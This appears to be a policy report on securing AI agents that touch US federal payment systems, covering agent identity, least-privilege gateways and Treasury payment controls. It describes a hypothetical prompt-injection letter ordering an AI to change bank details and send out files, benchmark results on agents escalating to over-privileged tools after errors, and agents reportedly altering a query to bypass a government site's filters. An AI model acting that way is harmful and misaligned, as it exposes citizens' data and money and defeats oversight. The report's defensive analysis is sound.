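NIST's *Back to the Future*, a staff post from August 2026, describes this kind of sharing as common and argues that each agent should instead have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for online identity, told NIST that lending an agent a login is equivalent to giving another person your password. Investigators can't tell from the logs whether the employee or the agent acted.

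The federal cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced joint guidance on AI agents in May with the National Security Agency and partners in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance recommends treating every agent as a distinct identity with tightly limited privileges, according to Enterprise Security Tech. TechInformed reported that privilege and accountability are two of the guidance's five risk areas.

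NIST has not yet turned this principle into detailed controls for agents. In October 2026, the agent guidance in its project now called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* was still only planned. The one draft listed was an outline for predictive AI, which produces forecasts or scores. Separately, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists many questions about how to identify agents and control their access. NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). Work was continuing in late October, when NIST staff published the second post in their series on agents, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Agencies that want to connect an agent to a payment system now have to adapt the existing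 controls themselves.

### Screening and training software

An agency can check the company that supplies an agent's model, but most of the screening has to come from testing. The advantage of testing over a background investigation is that the agency can run the agent on thousands of invented payment records and watch what it does, which would be impractical with a job applicant.

But the results apply only to the version that the agency tested. If the supplier replaces the model, an untested model starts using the same account. A sensible rule would require new tests after each change, just as a new employee can't rely on a predecessor's clearance. GAO's point about screening also applies here. The agency should write down how much testing it requires for access to a payment system, rather than decide separately for each agent.

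An AI agent gets instructions instead of training, and an agency can keep those instructions word for word for an auditor to read. That would be a better record than the bureau had for employee B, because it could not document what it had said at its briefing. But the record would only show what the agent was told. The agent might still misapply its instructions, or follow hostile text planted in an invoice it reads, which is known as prompt injection. So an agency shouldn't treat good instructions as a substitute for restricting the agent's account.

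### Who signs

A signature on the rules of behaviour is meant to show that the user knows the rules and to give the agency grounds for discipline. The inspector general warned that the bureau might be unable to discipline someone who had never signed. An AI agent can be made to produce a statement accepting the rules, but the statement serves neither purpose.

A person therefore has to sign for the agent. A commentator quoted by Enterprise Security Tech argued that every agent should have a human owner who approves what it can do, which systems it can touch and what risks it may take. This seems right, though the owner must be able to keep whatever promise they sign. They can answer for the task they gave the agent, the permissions they requested, the tests they ran and how quickly they respond when something goes wrong, but they can't honestly guarantee each step the agent will choose.

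Choosing the official responsible for an AI agent may be the hardest part. Employee B's exit interview was left undone with only two offices involved, both in the same department. An AI agent might involve a company that supplies the model, an IT office that installs the software, a program office that wants the results and an employee who sets the task. Each could reasonably assume that another had done the checks. The bureau that runs the payment system could avoid much of this confusion by refusing to issue credentials until one named official accepts responsibility, whichever office uses the agent.

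### Permissions that match the approval

If a ticket has a single field for the approved level of access, software can compare it with the account's actual permissions as soon as the administrator saves them. This check would have caught the read/write mistake, and with almost no changes it would work as well for AI agents as for people.

Agents need the check more urgently. Employee B's account had the wrong permissions for about a day before anyone could log in to it. An agent that is already running could use new permissions within seconds, even if no one intended harm. Correcting the error the next day would be too late if the agent had already altered a payment schedule.

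The right level of access is also harder to choose in advance for an AI agent than for a clerk, whose needs an official can usually work out from the job description. Booth and colleagues ask how to limit an agent to the permissions its task requires, a principle called least privilege, when its actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". They also ask whether an agent's permissions should change when it gains new tools, and how to tell whether a user may see the combined result when an agent draws on several sources.

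Given this uncertainty, it is safer to file a new request for each increase in the agent's access and have officials approve each request separately. A team in a hurry might instead amend the ticket every time the agent fails for lack of access, which would produce a ticket like employee B's with more entries.

### When an agent leaves

An employee may resign unexpectedly, but an agency can plan the end of an AI agent's access before the agent starts work. It can issue credentials that expire when the task ends, so nobody has to remember to remove them. The technology for this already exists, according to NIST's staff post, but developers often give agents long-lived keys because that is the fastest way to get them running. Anyone who obtains such a key can typically use it, and people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

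In an exit interview, an agency reminds a departing employee to protect the information they remember and return anything they still hold. Reminding a retired AI agent would serve no purpose, but the agency can have the agent's leftover notes and copies deleted, including any on the supplier's servers. This may make an agent easier to deal with than employee B, whom GAO still wanted the bureau to contact more than a year after the resignation.

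If the employee responsible for an agent leaves, the agency may close that person's account within two days while the agent keeps running under its own credentials. Nobody would then be answerable for the agent, and the people who understood its task might be gone. The exit checklist for employees should include every agent they own, and the agency should suspend each agent or assign it a new owner on the day the employee leaves.

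## Limiting what an AI agent can reach and do

An agency can match an AI agent's permissions to the approved ticket and still give the agent far more power than any one task needs. Officials usually approve access for a role, such as benefits clerk, and a role covers everything its holder might have to do in a year. Least privilege is stricter and allows only what the current task requires. Few organisations achieve it even for people and ordinary software. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a 2023 Microsoft report that accounts in cloud systems used only 1 percent of the permissions they held.

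### Why roles fit agents badly

Unneeded permissions usually do less harm when a person holds them than when an AI agent does. A clerk with access to a million files opens a few dozen a day, mostly for reasons a supervisor would recognise. An agent chooses its own steps and might use any permission that seems to help. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, argues that assigning permissions by role was always a compromise, because nobody could work out an employee's permissions afresh for every task. An agent's tasks arrive as text, so software can at least try to work out which permissions each task needs.

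Assigning permissions by role also makes dangerous combinations hard to see. Suppose an agent in a pensions office can read letters, change addresses and order replacement payment cards, all of which clerks do every day. If the agent did these things in sequence for the wrong person, a stranger could get access to a pensioner's money. An official who reviewed each permission separately might see no reason to refuse any of them.

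*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) describes two more things such a review can miss. An agent with no access to sensitive data may still be able to approve someone else's access. An agent may also extend its reach through other agents, for instance by writing a file that another agent reads and acts on.

Parisel proposes a distance score for finding risky pairs of agents. The base distance between two resources is 2^−(2D+1), where D is the depth in the organisation chart of the smallest unit that contains both. Multiplying this by a factor between 1 and 2 raises the distance for sensitive resources. Two systems in different bureaus share only the department, so D is 0 and their distance is between 0.5 and 1. Two systems in the same bureau have a D of 1 and a distance between 0.125 and 0.25. If two agents can message each other, or one can write something the other reads, the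 agency calculates the largest distance between their relevant permissions. It examines the pair if that distance reaches a threshold its security officials have chosen.

This theory has an illustrative example but no experiment to support it. It also depends heavily on how the agency is divided into bureaus. The agent that changes addresses and the agent that issues payment cards may well work in the same bureau, and a threshold designed to catch links between bureaus would miss them. An agency would still need explicit rules for pairs of permissions it already knows are dangerous together.

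### Whose authority the agent uses

An agent can log in with an employee's credentials or with its own. Borrowed credentials obscure who acted and usually give the agent all of the employee's permissions. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa give an example from GitHub, a website where programmers keep code in repositories. One common type of access token gives a coding agent about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can reach. Summarising the open problem reports in one repository requires two tools, both read-only.

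Giving the agent its own identity makes the records clearer but can let people get information they aren't authorized to see. Suppose the pensions office sets up one agent account with enough access to serve all twenty of its caseworkers, including two who handle restricted files. Any of the other eighteen could ask the agent about a restricted file, and the pension system would check only the agent's account, which has permission to open it. Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own authority on behalf of someone who doesn't have that authority.

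*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, argues that as well as checking for a valid credential, a system should check whether the right person has authorised the particular action for the current task. In practice, the agent would have its own identity and carry proof of which caseworker it is working for. The pension system would allow only actions that fall within the agent's limits, the caseworker's permissions and the task.

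This arrangement would also fit the Privacy Act's need-to-know exception, because every request would trace back to an employee with job duties. It doesn't work for an agent that runs overnight without a caseworker, which needs a separate account with narrower access.

### Five places to narrow access

Suppose a retired teacher named Ruth Keller writes to the pensions office to say she has moved. The office scans her letter into a case file and assigns the case to an AI agent. The agent has to find her record, replace the old address and confirm the change. The office can limit what the agent does at five points.

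An office can first limit which tools it gives an agent. An agent that processes address changes needs to open its assigned case, look up and change an address, and send a standard confirmation. It doesn't need tools for changing bank details, querying the database or managing accounts, so the office leaves them out. Leaving out a tool is only a partial protection if the agent's credentials still permit the same action. An agent that can write and run its own code might use broad credentials to reach the database without any of the provided tools.

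Each tool call then passes through a gateway, a piece of software between the agent and the pension system. The gateway checks whether Keller's case is still open, whether the office assigned it to this agent, and whether the agent has already changed the address. Surapani and colleagues treat the moment an agent tries to use a tool as the right time to decide on authorisation. An earlier approval can't reflect what the agent has done since.

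The gateway also checks the arguments, meaning the details the agent fills in. To change an address, the agent would normally supply a record number and the new address. The gateway can instead take the record number from the case, so the agent cannot alter anyone else's record by mistake. It can also reject the change if the new address is not a single valid postal address.

The fourth limit applies to the data the agent receives. To match Keller to the letter, it needs only her name, her old address and perhaps her date of birth. A careless design would return her whole record, including her Social Security number, bank account and medical notes, which the agent or the company that runs the model could then leak.

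Finally, the office limits delegation. The agent may ask a second agent to check that the new address exists. The second agent receives only the address and has no account in the pension system. Surapani and colleagues write that in a well-formed system authority can only shrink as one agent hands work to another. The office should also prevent either agent from approving more access for the other.

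If a thief forged Keller's letter, the change could still pass all five checks, because the thief wants to change just one address to another valid address, which the agent is permitted to do. A mistaken change could also pass if the agent misread 14 Elm Street as 41 Elm Street and both houses existed.

The five limits also take work to build and maintain. An office with three hundred kinds of task has to decide what each one needs, while a general database tool would cover most of them within a week. But the general tool lets the agent choose between narrow and powerful methods, so it matters much more which kind the agent tends to choose.

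### What agents choose when they have more than they need

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested those habits in 544 simulated scenarios. Each gave an agent a task and six tools, any of which could complete it. Three had ordinary privileges and three had more than the task required. The first call to an ordinary tool failed with a temporary error, such as a dropped connection. The agent had five turns, enough to try all three ordinary tools or to retry one.

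In one scenario, which resembles Keller's case, an agent has to change an employee's manager in a personnel system. The ordinary tools go through the normal workflow, with its validation and audit log. One of the powerful tools writes directly to the employee database, and another uses master credentials to update every corporate directory.

The researchers counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool when it had not yet tried an ordinary one. Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30 percent of scenarios. The small open model Qwen3-8B did it in 64.9 percent, while GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5 stayed below 10 percent. In government scenarios, rates ranged from 3.2 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 58.7 percent for Qwen3-8B.

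Most models chose powerful tools after something had failed. GPT-5.2 chose one immediately in only 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. This is a concern for agencies with old systems, where temporary errors are common.

Teaching a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce its over-privileged choices. One such method cut a Qwen model's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9 to 6.7 percent, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4 to 60.7 percent. Training aimed at privilege worked better and lowered Qwen3-8B's rate to 27 percent.

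In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (October 2026), Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues ran the same 544 scenarios on eight models. Without guidance, the models chose over-privileged tools in 1.5 to 63.4 percent of scenarios. The researchers also ran three of the models without failures. Two of those chose over-privileged tools in only 8.1 and 6.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 56.6 and 63.4 percent with failures.

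They then tried two simple remedies. One was to label each tool with its privilege class (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. The other was to instruct the models to prefer the least privilege and to retry at the same level after an error. The table shows the results for five of the models.

| Model | Over-privileged choices, no guidance | With labels and instruction | Completed without a powerful tool, no guidance | With labels and instruction |
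|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4% | 6.8% | 11.8% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 2.9% | 18.8% | 51.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 1.7% | 5.5% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 0.0% | 50.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 0.9% | 11.9% | 20.0% |

The second and third columns look like a solution, but the last two are less encouraging. The benchmark stops counting a choice as over-privileged once the agent has tried each ordinary tool, even though every one of them would have worked on a second call. With labels alone, many agents went through the three ordinary tools, collected three errors and then used a powerful tool anyway. The instruction made more of them retry. (A control label showing response times, which have nothing to do with privilege, didn't reduce the over-privileged choices of any model.)

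Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors, so without guidance it completed only 19.9 percent of the tasks by any means. In a pensions office, that may be the better way to fail, since someone can run the case again later.

The percentages can change when the study is repeated. Llama-3.1-8B scored 55.9 percent in the original study and 12.9 percent in the repeat, where it often responded to an error by calling a tool that didn't exist. The tested models are also not the newest. Parkinson and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to draft their labels but tested the older Sonnet 4.6. Every scenario included three powerful tools the agent didn't need, so the results measure a tendency to overreach, not how often an agent would do so in a real office.

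That last point works in the pensions office's favour. If the office never supplies a powerful tool, and the agent's credentials don't grant the same power, the agent's tendency to choose such tools hardly matters. Parkinson and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and recommend using labels in addition to enforcement, not instead of it.

An agent can also use more access than it needs when handling an ordinary request, even without an attacker or an error. *FORTIS* (2026), a benchmark of over-privilege in agent skills, found that models treated a request covering several items as a reason to use a tool with access to many resources, when they could have used a narrower tool several times. For example, an agent asked to correct three pensioners' addresses might open a bulk editor instead of editing each record separately.

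### Permissions computed for each task

Writing a list of permissions for every kind of task is slow, so Noyan tested whether software could do it. The September 2026 evaluation used 600 invented tasks at an invented company with six departments. Each task had a label listing the minimum permissions it needed from a set of fifteen, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. Noyan trained a small language model on 500 of the tasks to predict the permissions from the task description, then tested it on the other 100.

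The test weighted permissions by risk. Four high-risk permissions counted 3 points each, eight medium-risk ones counted 2, and three low-risk ones counted 1, so an agent with all fifteen scored 31. Limits based on the department's role removed 8.65 points on average, or 27.9 percent. Adding the model's prediction raised the reduction to 26.15 points, or 84.4 percent.

An agent with every permission in the company is an easy baseline to beat. A reasonably careful agency might have role limits. Compared with role limits alone, the model removed 78.3 percent of the remaining points, which is still a large improvement.

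In the combined system, 23 percent of tasks were wrongly denied at least one permission they needed. At that rate, an office that handles a thousand cases a day would have about 230 that failed or needed someone to step in. The 84.4 percent figure counts these wrongly removed permissions as reductions in risk, so a system that denied everything would score 100 percent.

Noyan decided before the test that the model should be deployed only if it denied a needed permission on fewer than 10 percent of tasks and had a precision of at least 0.90. No setting met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, given six examples instead of training, denied a needed permission on 11 percent of tasks but granted an unneeded one on 42 percent. At comparable settings, the rates for Noyan's model were 21 and 23 percent, respectively.

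Some of the remaining error comes from the permissions, not the model. The "read the database" permission alone accounted for 34 percent of the remaining excess risk, because it covers both harmless and sensitive tables. A pensions office could reduce this risk by requiring separate permissions for reading addresses and reading medical notes.

Noyan also tried rules against dangerous pairs of permissions, such as reading a database and sending web requests. The rules added nothing while the model was working. When the model was switched off and the rules were applied to everything a department might do, they blocked 6 to 31 percent of legitimate tasks in three departments. Nearly all of these tasks would have used only one of the two permissions. It would make more sense to block the second permission when the agent tries to use it, but Noyan did not test that.

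The method also depends on who writes the task description. If the pensions office writes "change of address" and a case number, the sender of the letter cannot influence the agent's permissions. If the office's software copies the whole letter into the description, the sender can. Noyan acknowledges that the model will grant too many permissions if an attacker has tampered with the description.

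### A hostile letter in the case file

The same weakness affects the agent. Suppose the scanned letter contains a paragraph in tiny print instructing any AI that processes it to change Keller's bank account and send copies of other pensioners' files to an outside address. A clerk would probably find this strange. A language model receives both the office's instructions and the letter as text, and it cannot always distinguish instructions from material it should only read, so it may follow the ones in the letter. This kind of attack is called prompt injection.

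Surapani and colleagues describe prompt injection as a way around authorisation. A person who has no right to change a pension record can hide instructions in text the agent reads, and the agent, which does have that right, may make the change. Checking the agent's identity won't catch this, because the request comes from the agent.

In May 2025, researchers reported that hostile text in a public GitHub repository had led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa point out that a token with read-only access to one repository would have prevented this. They add that the user's next task might be to repair code, which a read-only token does not allow.

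In Keller's case, the five limits would block most of the instructions in the hidden paragraph. The agent has no tool for changing bank details, the gateway won't open another pensioner's record, and the confirmation goes out as a standard letter. But a hostile letter could still lead the agent to enter a false address, because changing the address is its job. The limits reduce the damage from a successful attack but don't stop the agent from being fooled.

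An agency shouldn't rely on a low attack success rate, because a rate measured on known attacks may not apply to attacks that use a new kind of hidden text. An agent that lacks permission for an action can't take it, however often attacks succeed in misleading the agent.

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa adopt a stricter rule from Meta, under which one session may not combine all three of untrusted text, sensitive data, and the ability to make changes or send data outside. They would also make the restriction last for the whole session, because taking away an agent's access to a file doesn't remove what it has already read.

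Changing Keller's address seems to need all three. The office could split the work between two sessions. The first would read the letter and produce only a postal address, and the second would open her record and enter it. The hidden paragraph would then probably not reach the second session, because the gateway accepts only an address. A false address would still get through, and the office would have to design the handover carefully, since the proposed restriction cannot track data passed to an unrelated program.

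### Expiry, isolation and undoing mistakes

Credentials that expire limit how long someone can use a mistaken grant or a stolen credential. GitHub can already issue tokens that last one hour and cover only named repositories. A one-hour credential would have expired long before anyone corrected the Treasury's mistaken read/write grant. For Keller's case, the office could issue a credential that covers a single record for fifteen minutes, though the agent could still enter the wrong address during that time.

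Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose a more flexible scheme, which they call elastic least privilege. An agent starts with very little authority and can temporarily gain more, up to a maximum that its owner has set. Each increase uses part of a budget, and uses more of it as the session gets closer to a forbidden combination of three risky properties. An increase uses 1.5 times the normal amount if the agent already has one of these properties, and 3 times if it has two. The system always refuses the third, however much of the budget is left.

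They have not built or tested the full scheme. The October experiment with labels tested one part of it, whether an agent chooses better when it can see what each tool costs, and the results were mixed. The enforced budget is probably more valuable, since it would work even if the agent ignored the prices.

The office can limit where an agent sends data by running it on an isolated machine that can connect only to the gateway and the model, not to the open internet or other government systems. An agent that writes its own code would then have nowhere to send a copied file. It also couldn't look up a postal code online unless the office provided a tool for that.

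Employees should be able to stop an agent whether or not it cooperates. Revoking its credentials at the gateway blocks its next call, whereas typing "stop" only gives the model more text to interpret. The revocation must also cover any agents it has handed work to, such as the address checker, which may otherwise keep running after the main agent has lost access.

Stopping partway through a task can also leave records inconsistent. If the agent has changed Keller's address in the pension system but not in the mailing system, her letters may go to her old address while her pension record shows the new one. Database software has long dealt with this by making a group of changes take effect together or not at all, and the office can require the same here.

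It can also keep the old address, wait a few days before relying on the new one, and write to Keller at both. If a thief forged the letter, the notice to her old address gives her a chance to object before anything valuable goes to the new one. None of this helps with an irreversible action, such as emailing a medical file to a stranger, so an agent should not be able to take one just because it might occasionally be convenient.

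### OpenAI's agents on government websites

On 25 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways. The agents were OpenAI's own and worked from outside the government; no agency had connected them to its records. ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026) reports that they accessed public information on two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, and public data from the Census Bureau. OpenAI found no use of SEC credentials, no access to accounts or non-public information and no changes to SEC data.

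A separate investigation by Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, found a more serious incident at the Education Department. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 17 June agents made more than 200,000 requests for data from the department's public civil rights website. At one point they altered a query, apparently to get around the site's filters. The attempt was rudimentary and failed. The investigators found no sign that the agents had obtained non-public information, and the department reported no impact on its website or databases.

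The evidence connecting these agents to OpenAI is good but incomplete. More than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai". OpenAI said it was reviewing Transluce's report. Two weeks earlier, Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, had reported similar activity elsewhere.

The agents' task seems to have been harmless. Their requests match a question from a public test of web research: which of four states had the highest ratio of school counsellors to students who reported race-related harassment or bullying? Cable and colleagues infer that someone was grading the agents on finding obscure facts, and that nobody had asked them to hack anything.

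This looks a lot like the experiments in which agents turned to more powerful tools after an ordinary one failed. The resemblance is only suggestive, because the investigators could not see the agents' reasoning and don't know why they altered the query. But the incident undermines the idea that an agency can judge an agent's risk by how harmless its task seems. The agents chose to make the attempt and it still failed, so whatever protected the website did not depend on their good behaviour.

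The agents also had no government accounts. An agent inside an agency would start with credentials, so if it kept searching for a missing figure, it could go through records the public can't see. Agencies therefore have more reason than public website owners to check each call's arguments and cap the number of calls.

### Where official guidance stands

NIST has published a paper on agent identity, in February, and CISA has published its guide, but NIST has still not issued detailed controls for agents. On 2 December 2026, the overlays that will adapt NIST's security catalogue to single agents and to groups of agents were still only proposals, according to its project page.

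Agencies must meanwhile choose their own limits, and some of these have no settled answer. Surapani and colleagues name limits on accumulation as one of the main unsolved problems. The gateway in Keller's case would let an agent open one record for each case, and each call would be correct. After ten thousand cases, the agent may have read ten thousand people's addresses and dates of birth. The pensions office can at least cap the number of records per day and clear the agent's working notes after each case, so that the details don't build up in one place.

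## Controls on the payment itself

Under the government's usual process, an AI agent cannot pay anyone by itself, whatever its permissions. One official has to enter the payment and another has to certify it, and the Treasury runs its own checks before the money goes out. These controls predate AI agents, and their gaps already let human errors through.

### Entering, certifying and disbursing

An agency that uses the Secure Payment System must assign data entry and certification to different people. An official who enters a fake payment therefore cannot get it paid unless a colleague helps or fails to catch it. Agencies that send international payments on their own authority divide the work in much the same way.

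Federal law also separates certifying from disbursing. The Treasury may pay out money only as a certified voucher directs, the Congressional Research Service explains. The certification must come from the head of the agency or from "an officer or employee" with the head's written authorisation. (A voucher is a formal request to pay, and an electronic payment schedule does the same job.)

The Treasury Office of Inspector General took random samples of 77 domestic and 81 international payment schedules from late 2024 and early 2025. For nearly all of them, it checked whether different people had entered and certified the schedule, and it reported no case in which one person had done both. The test could not measure how carefully the certifier had reviewed the schedule.

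### The certifying officer's liability

The U.S. Code's *Responsibilities and relief from liability of certifying officials* makes certifying officers responsible for the facts in the certificate and its supporting records, the arithmetic, and the legality of the payment. An officer must repay, with their own money, any payment that the law prohibited or that was wrong because the certificate was inaccurate or misleading.

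An officer can ask for relief on either of two grounds. One is that they relied on official records and could not have discovered the truth "by reasonable diligence and inquiry". The other is that the government took on the obligation in good faith and received value for the money, and no law specifically prohibited the payment. Congress gave the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, the power to grant relief. The Justice Department concluded in 1991 that this was unconstitutional, and officers now petition through their own agency, according to the Bureau of the Fiscal Service's *Certifying Officer Training*.

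GAO has observed that the volume of invoices in a large agency makes it "virtually impossible" for an officer to read every one, so officers have to rely on the systems, controls and staff that process the payments. Under the U.S. Code's *Auditing and Settling Accounts*, an officer who follows an approved procedure in good faith is not liable for vouchers that the procedure left unaudited, as long as the officer and the agency head diligently try to recover the money.

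The liability probably works better as an incentive than as a way to recover money. Nobody could repay a $50 million mistake from a government salary, but the risk gives an officer a good reason to ask how a system works before signing for its output.

### Could software hold either role?

Under the current statute, software cannot lawfully certify a payment because it is neither an officer nor an employee. It also has no money of its own to repay an improper payment. An agency could give an AI agent a certifying officer's digital credentials, but the officer would presumably still be liable for whatever the agent signed. An officer who had never looked at the payments would also struggle to show reasonable diligence.

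More likely, an AI tool will summarise the records and the officer will sign after reading the summary. The law is less clear in this case, because the invoice and the contract are official records but an AI tool's summary of them may not be. An officer who could have caught an error by opening the invoice might not get relief.

Data entry is easier to hand over to an agent than certification. The inspector general describes the data entry operator as an official or employee whom the agency has designated, so an agent could not formally hold this role either. But that definition seems to come from the Treasury's procedures, which the Treasury could change more easily than Congress could change the rule on certification. Agencies already send the Treasury files containing many schedules at once, so an agent could build such a file and leave an employee to submit it.

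If one AI agent prepares a payment and another copy of the same model advises the certifying officer, both may misread an invoice in the same way. The separation between preparing and certifying payments could then become a formality. The officer needs to see the original documents, at least for the payments they choose to check.

### The automatic checks

The Treasury's systems first validate a schedule by checking that it is in the proper form, certified and correctly computed. Since February 2025, agencies have had to include codes for the fund account and transaction type with every payment. Miskell (2026), in *Statement of Renata Miskell*, testified for the Treasury that it now confirms these codes are valid and that the account has enough money. If a schedule fails validation, the Treasury can reject it and leave the agency to correct it. A payment for work nobody did can still pass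 if its codes and sums are right.

The next check is Do Not Pay, the matching service described earlier. Agencies can search it themselves before they approve a payment. They can also send a query or a file to the Treasury, which flags payees with a higher risk of fraud (Bracken, 2026, *Fighting fraud at financial agencies is ‘all about prevention’ and collaboration*).

A match in Do Not Pay does not automatically stop a payment. The agency has to decide what the match means, and often it means little. For example, the government may have barred a company from new contracts but still owe it money under an old one. If the agency held back that money, it could owe interest, because it normally has to pay contractors within 30 days.

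The Treasury has also long compared payments with death records at the moment of payment, after the agency has certified them. A match at that stage usually doesn't stop the payment, and the agency records afterwards whether it was proper. An agency can ask the Treasury to stop matched payments automatically, as the Office of Personnel Management has done for "conclusive" matches.

In March 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14249, which led the Treasury to add a check before certification. If a payee appears to be dead, the Treasury returns the payment to the agency for review. This is a much better time to check than after certification, because no officer has signed and no money has moved. Since 30 September 2026 the Treasury has also checked who owns the bank account and whether a taxpayer number is present and in the right format.

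In the last check, the Treasury Offset Program compares the payee's name and taxpayer number with a list of people and companies that owe money to federal agencies or participating states. If it finds a match, it withholds as much as the law allows, and the payee receives the rest. Some kinds of payment are exempt.

### What the inspector general found

In its June 2026 audit, the inspector general concluded that payment controls were generally working, and it found no evidence of fraud. It also found four weaknesses, none of which involved AI.

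An agency that makes international payments on its own authority submitted six payment schedules twice. The system did not reject repeated schedule numbers, so nearly $300,000 went out a second time, and the agency took 38 days to recover it. The auditors' random sample missed the duplicates, but they found them by filtering the data for anomalies. A simple automatic check could have caught them before the money went out. The Fiscal Service has promised to block repeated numbers, but it also said the paying agency was at fault for certifying the duplicates.

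The domestic system accepted taxpayer numbers that could not be real, such as ones containing letters or the same digit nine times. A search of two months of payments found more than 560,000 with such numbers, worth about $23 billion. The auditors could not tell how many were improper. About 98 percent came from the Internal Revenue Service, so the cause may be that agency's practice more than scattered typing errors. Agencies may sometimes have a good reason to use a dummy number, since the auditors recommended that they notify the Fiscal Service when they need one. But a payment without a real number can't be matched to a debt. The new format check should catch many of these numbers, though the Treasury has not published its results.

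The Fiscal Service had also never compared payments in its international system with the list of debtors, although that system began operating in 2004. At the auditors' request, it checked about two months of payments from three agencies and found more than 13,000, worth over $18 million, to people with recorded debts. Not all of that money was eligible for withholding. The Fiscal Service says it can't yet make these comparisons because buying and valuing foreign currency complicates them.

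The fourth weakness directly affects the separation of duties. Agencies use enrolment forms to appoint the people who enter and certify payments, and the Fiscal Service is supposed to accept only complete ones. Auditors tested 66 forms and found that it had accepted 31 (47 percent) with information missing, in some cases the appointee's signature or training completion date. The auditors did not choose the forms at random, so the percentage can't be generalized to all forms. An unsigned form is poor evidence that an officer accepted personal liability. The Fiscal Service says two levels of supervisors now review each form.

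An AI agent could make the duplicate problem worse. An agent that resubmits a schedule after receiving no reply would repeat the human mistake much faster. If it also generated a new schedule number for each attempt, a ban on repeated numbers would not catch the duplicate. The system would also need to compare payees, amounts and invoice numbers.

### The growth of Do Not Pay

Do Not Pay used to reach only a small part of the government. Access rose from about 4 percent of federal programs to 99 percent in fiscal year 2026, according to Treasury figures in *Treasury Expands Do Not Pay to 99% of Federal Programs* (2026). The Treasury screened over 2.3 billion records that year, compared with 641 million the year before. (The 4 percent figure seems to be older than the Treasury's comparison suggests, because Miskell gave it for fiscal 2024. It covers only programs that had completed the legal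 steps to use every database.)

In fiscal 2024, 15 of the 48 agencies that reported using the system said it was not effective in preventing their improper payments. Some need information it doesn't contain, such as an applicant's assets.

The new check before certification covered more than 1.1 billion payments in fiscal 2026, worth about $3.7 trillion. The Treasury returned about 13,500 of them, worth $175 million, because the payee appeared to be dead. This saving is useful but small compared with improper payments across the government, which GAO put at $186 billion in fiscal 2025, as reported in Global Government Forum's *US federal agencies’ estimated improper payments rose to $186bn in 2025*. Agencies attributed only about $1.5 billion of their fiscal 2024 overpayments to problems with death data.

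The Treasury has not published an error rate for the new check. Its October announcement described the returned money as payments that "would have gone to deceased individuals", which treats every flag as correct. An earlier announcement, the Treasury Department's *Treasury Successfully Implements New Safeguard to Stop Payments to Deceased Individuals*, more cautiously described about 4,900 payments "associated with deceased payees" that went back to agencies for review. Neither announcement gives how many flagged payees turned out to be alive, or how many dead payees the check missed.

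The Treasury had returned about one payment in 180,000 by the time of the earlier announcement, but it returned about one in 25,000 of the roughly 215 million payments it screened after that. The rate may have risen because the Treasury started screening riskier kinds of payment, obtained better death records or began matching more loosely. Only looser matching would be worrying, and the published totals aren't detailed enough to show whether that was the cause.

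The Defense Department reported in fiscal 2024 that most of its Do Not Pay matches were false positives, for example because a vendor's taxpayer number was the same as a dead person's Social Security number. It had historically judged every flagged payment to be proper. This experience may apply more to vendor payments than to benefits, but it shows why the number of matches is a poor measure of success.

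### What a small error rate would cost

Suppose an AI tool screened all 1.3 billion payments that the Fiscal Service makes in a year and wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of them, or 1.3 million payments. Reviewing those at ten minutes each would take about 217,000 hours, which is a year of full-time work for about 104 people. The table shows how the number of staff needed changes with the error rate and review time, assuming each person works 2,080 hours a year with no holidays.

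| Wrongly flagged | Payments a year | Staff at ten minutes each | Staff at one hour each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 13,000 | 1 | 6 |
| 0.01% | 130,000 | 10 | 63 |
| 0.1% | 1.3 million | 104 | 625 |
| 1% | 13 million | 1,042 | 6,250 |

These rates are hypothetical. The Treasury's death check returned about 0.001 percent of payments, so its rate of wrong flags must be far below 0.1 percent even if every return was a mistake. A tool that checks for unusual patterns would probably flag many more payments than one that checks for a date of death.

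When bad payments are rare, a tool that is right about 99.9 percent of proper payments can still be wrong about most of the payments it flags. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, which oversees the main public health insurance programs, reported screening a billion payments through Do Not Pay in fiscal 2024 and preventing 363,386 of them. A tool that wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of a billion payments would produce a million wrong flags, or nearly three for every payment the agency prevented.

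Agencies may tolerate some improper payments if checking would cost more than it saves, such as spending $2 of staff time to save $1. But that calculation counts only the government's money, not the harm to someone who can't pay for rent or medicine while a correct payment is on hold.

### Payments stopped by mistake

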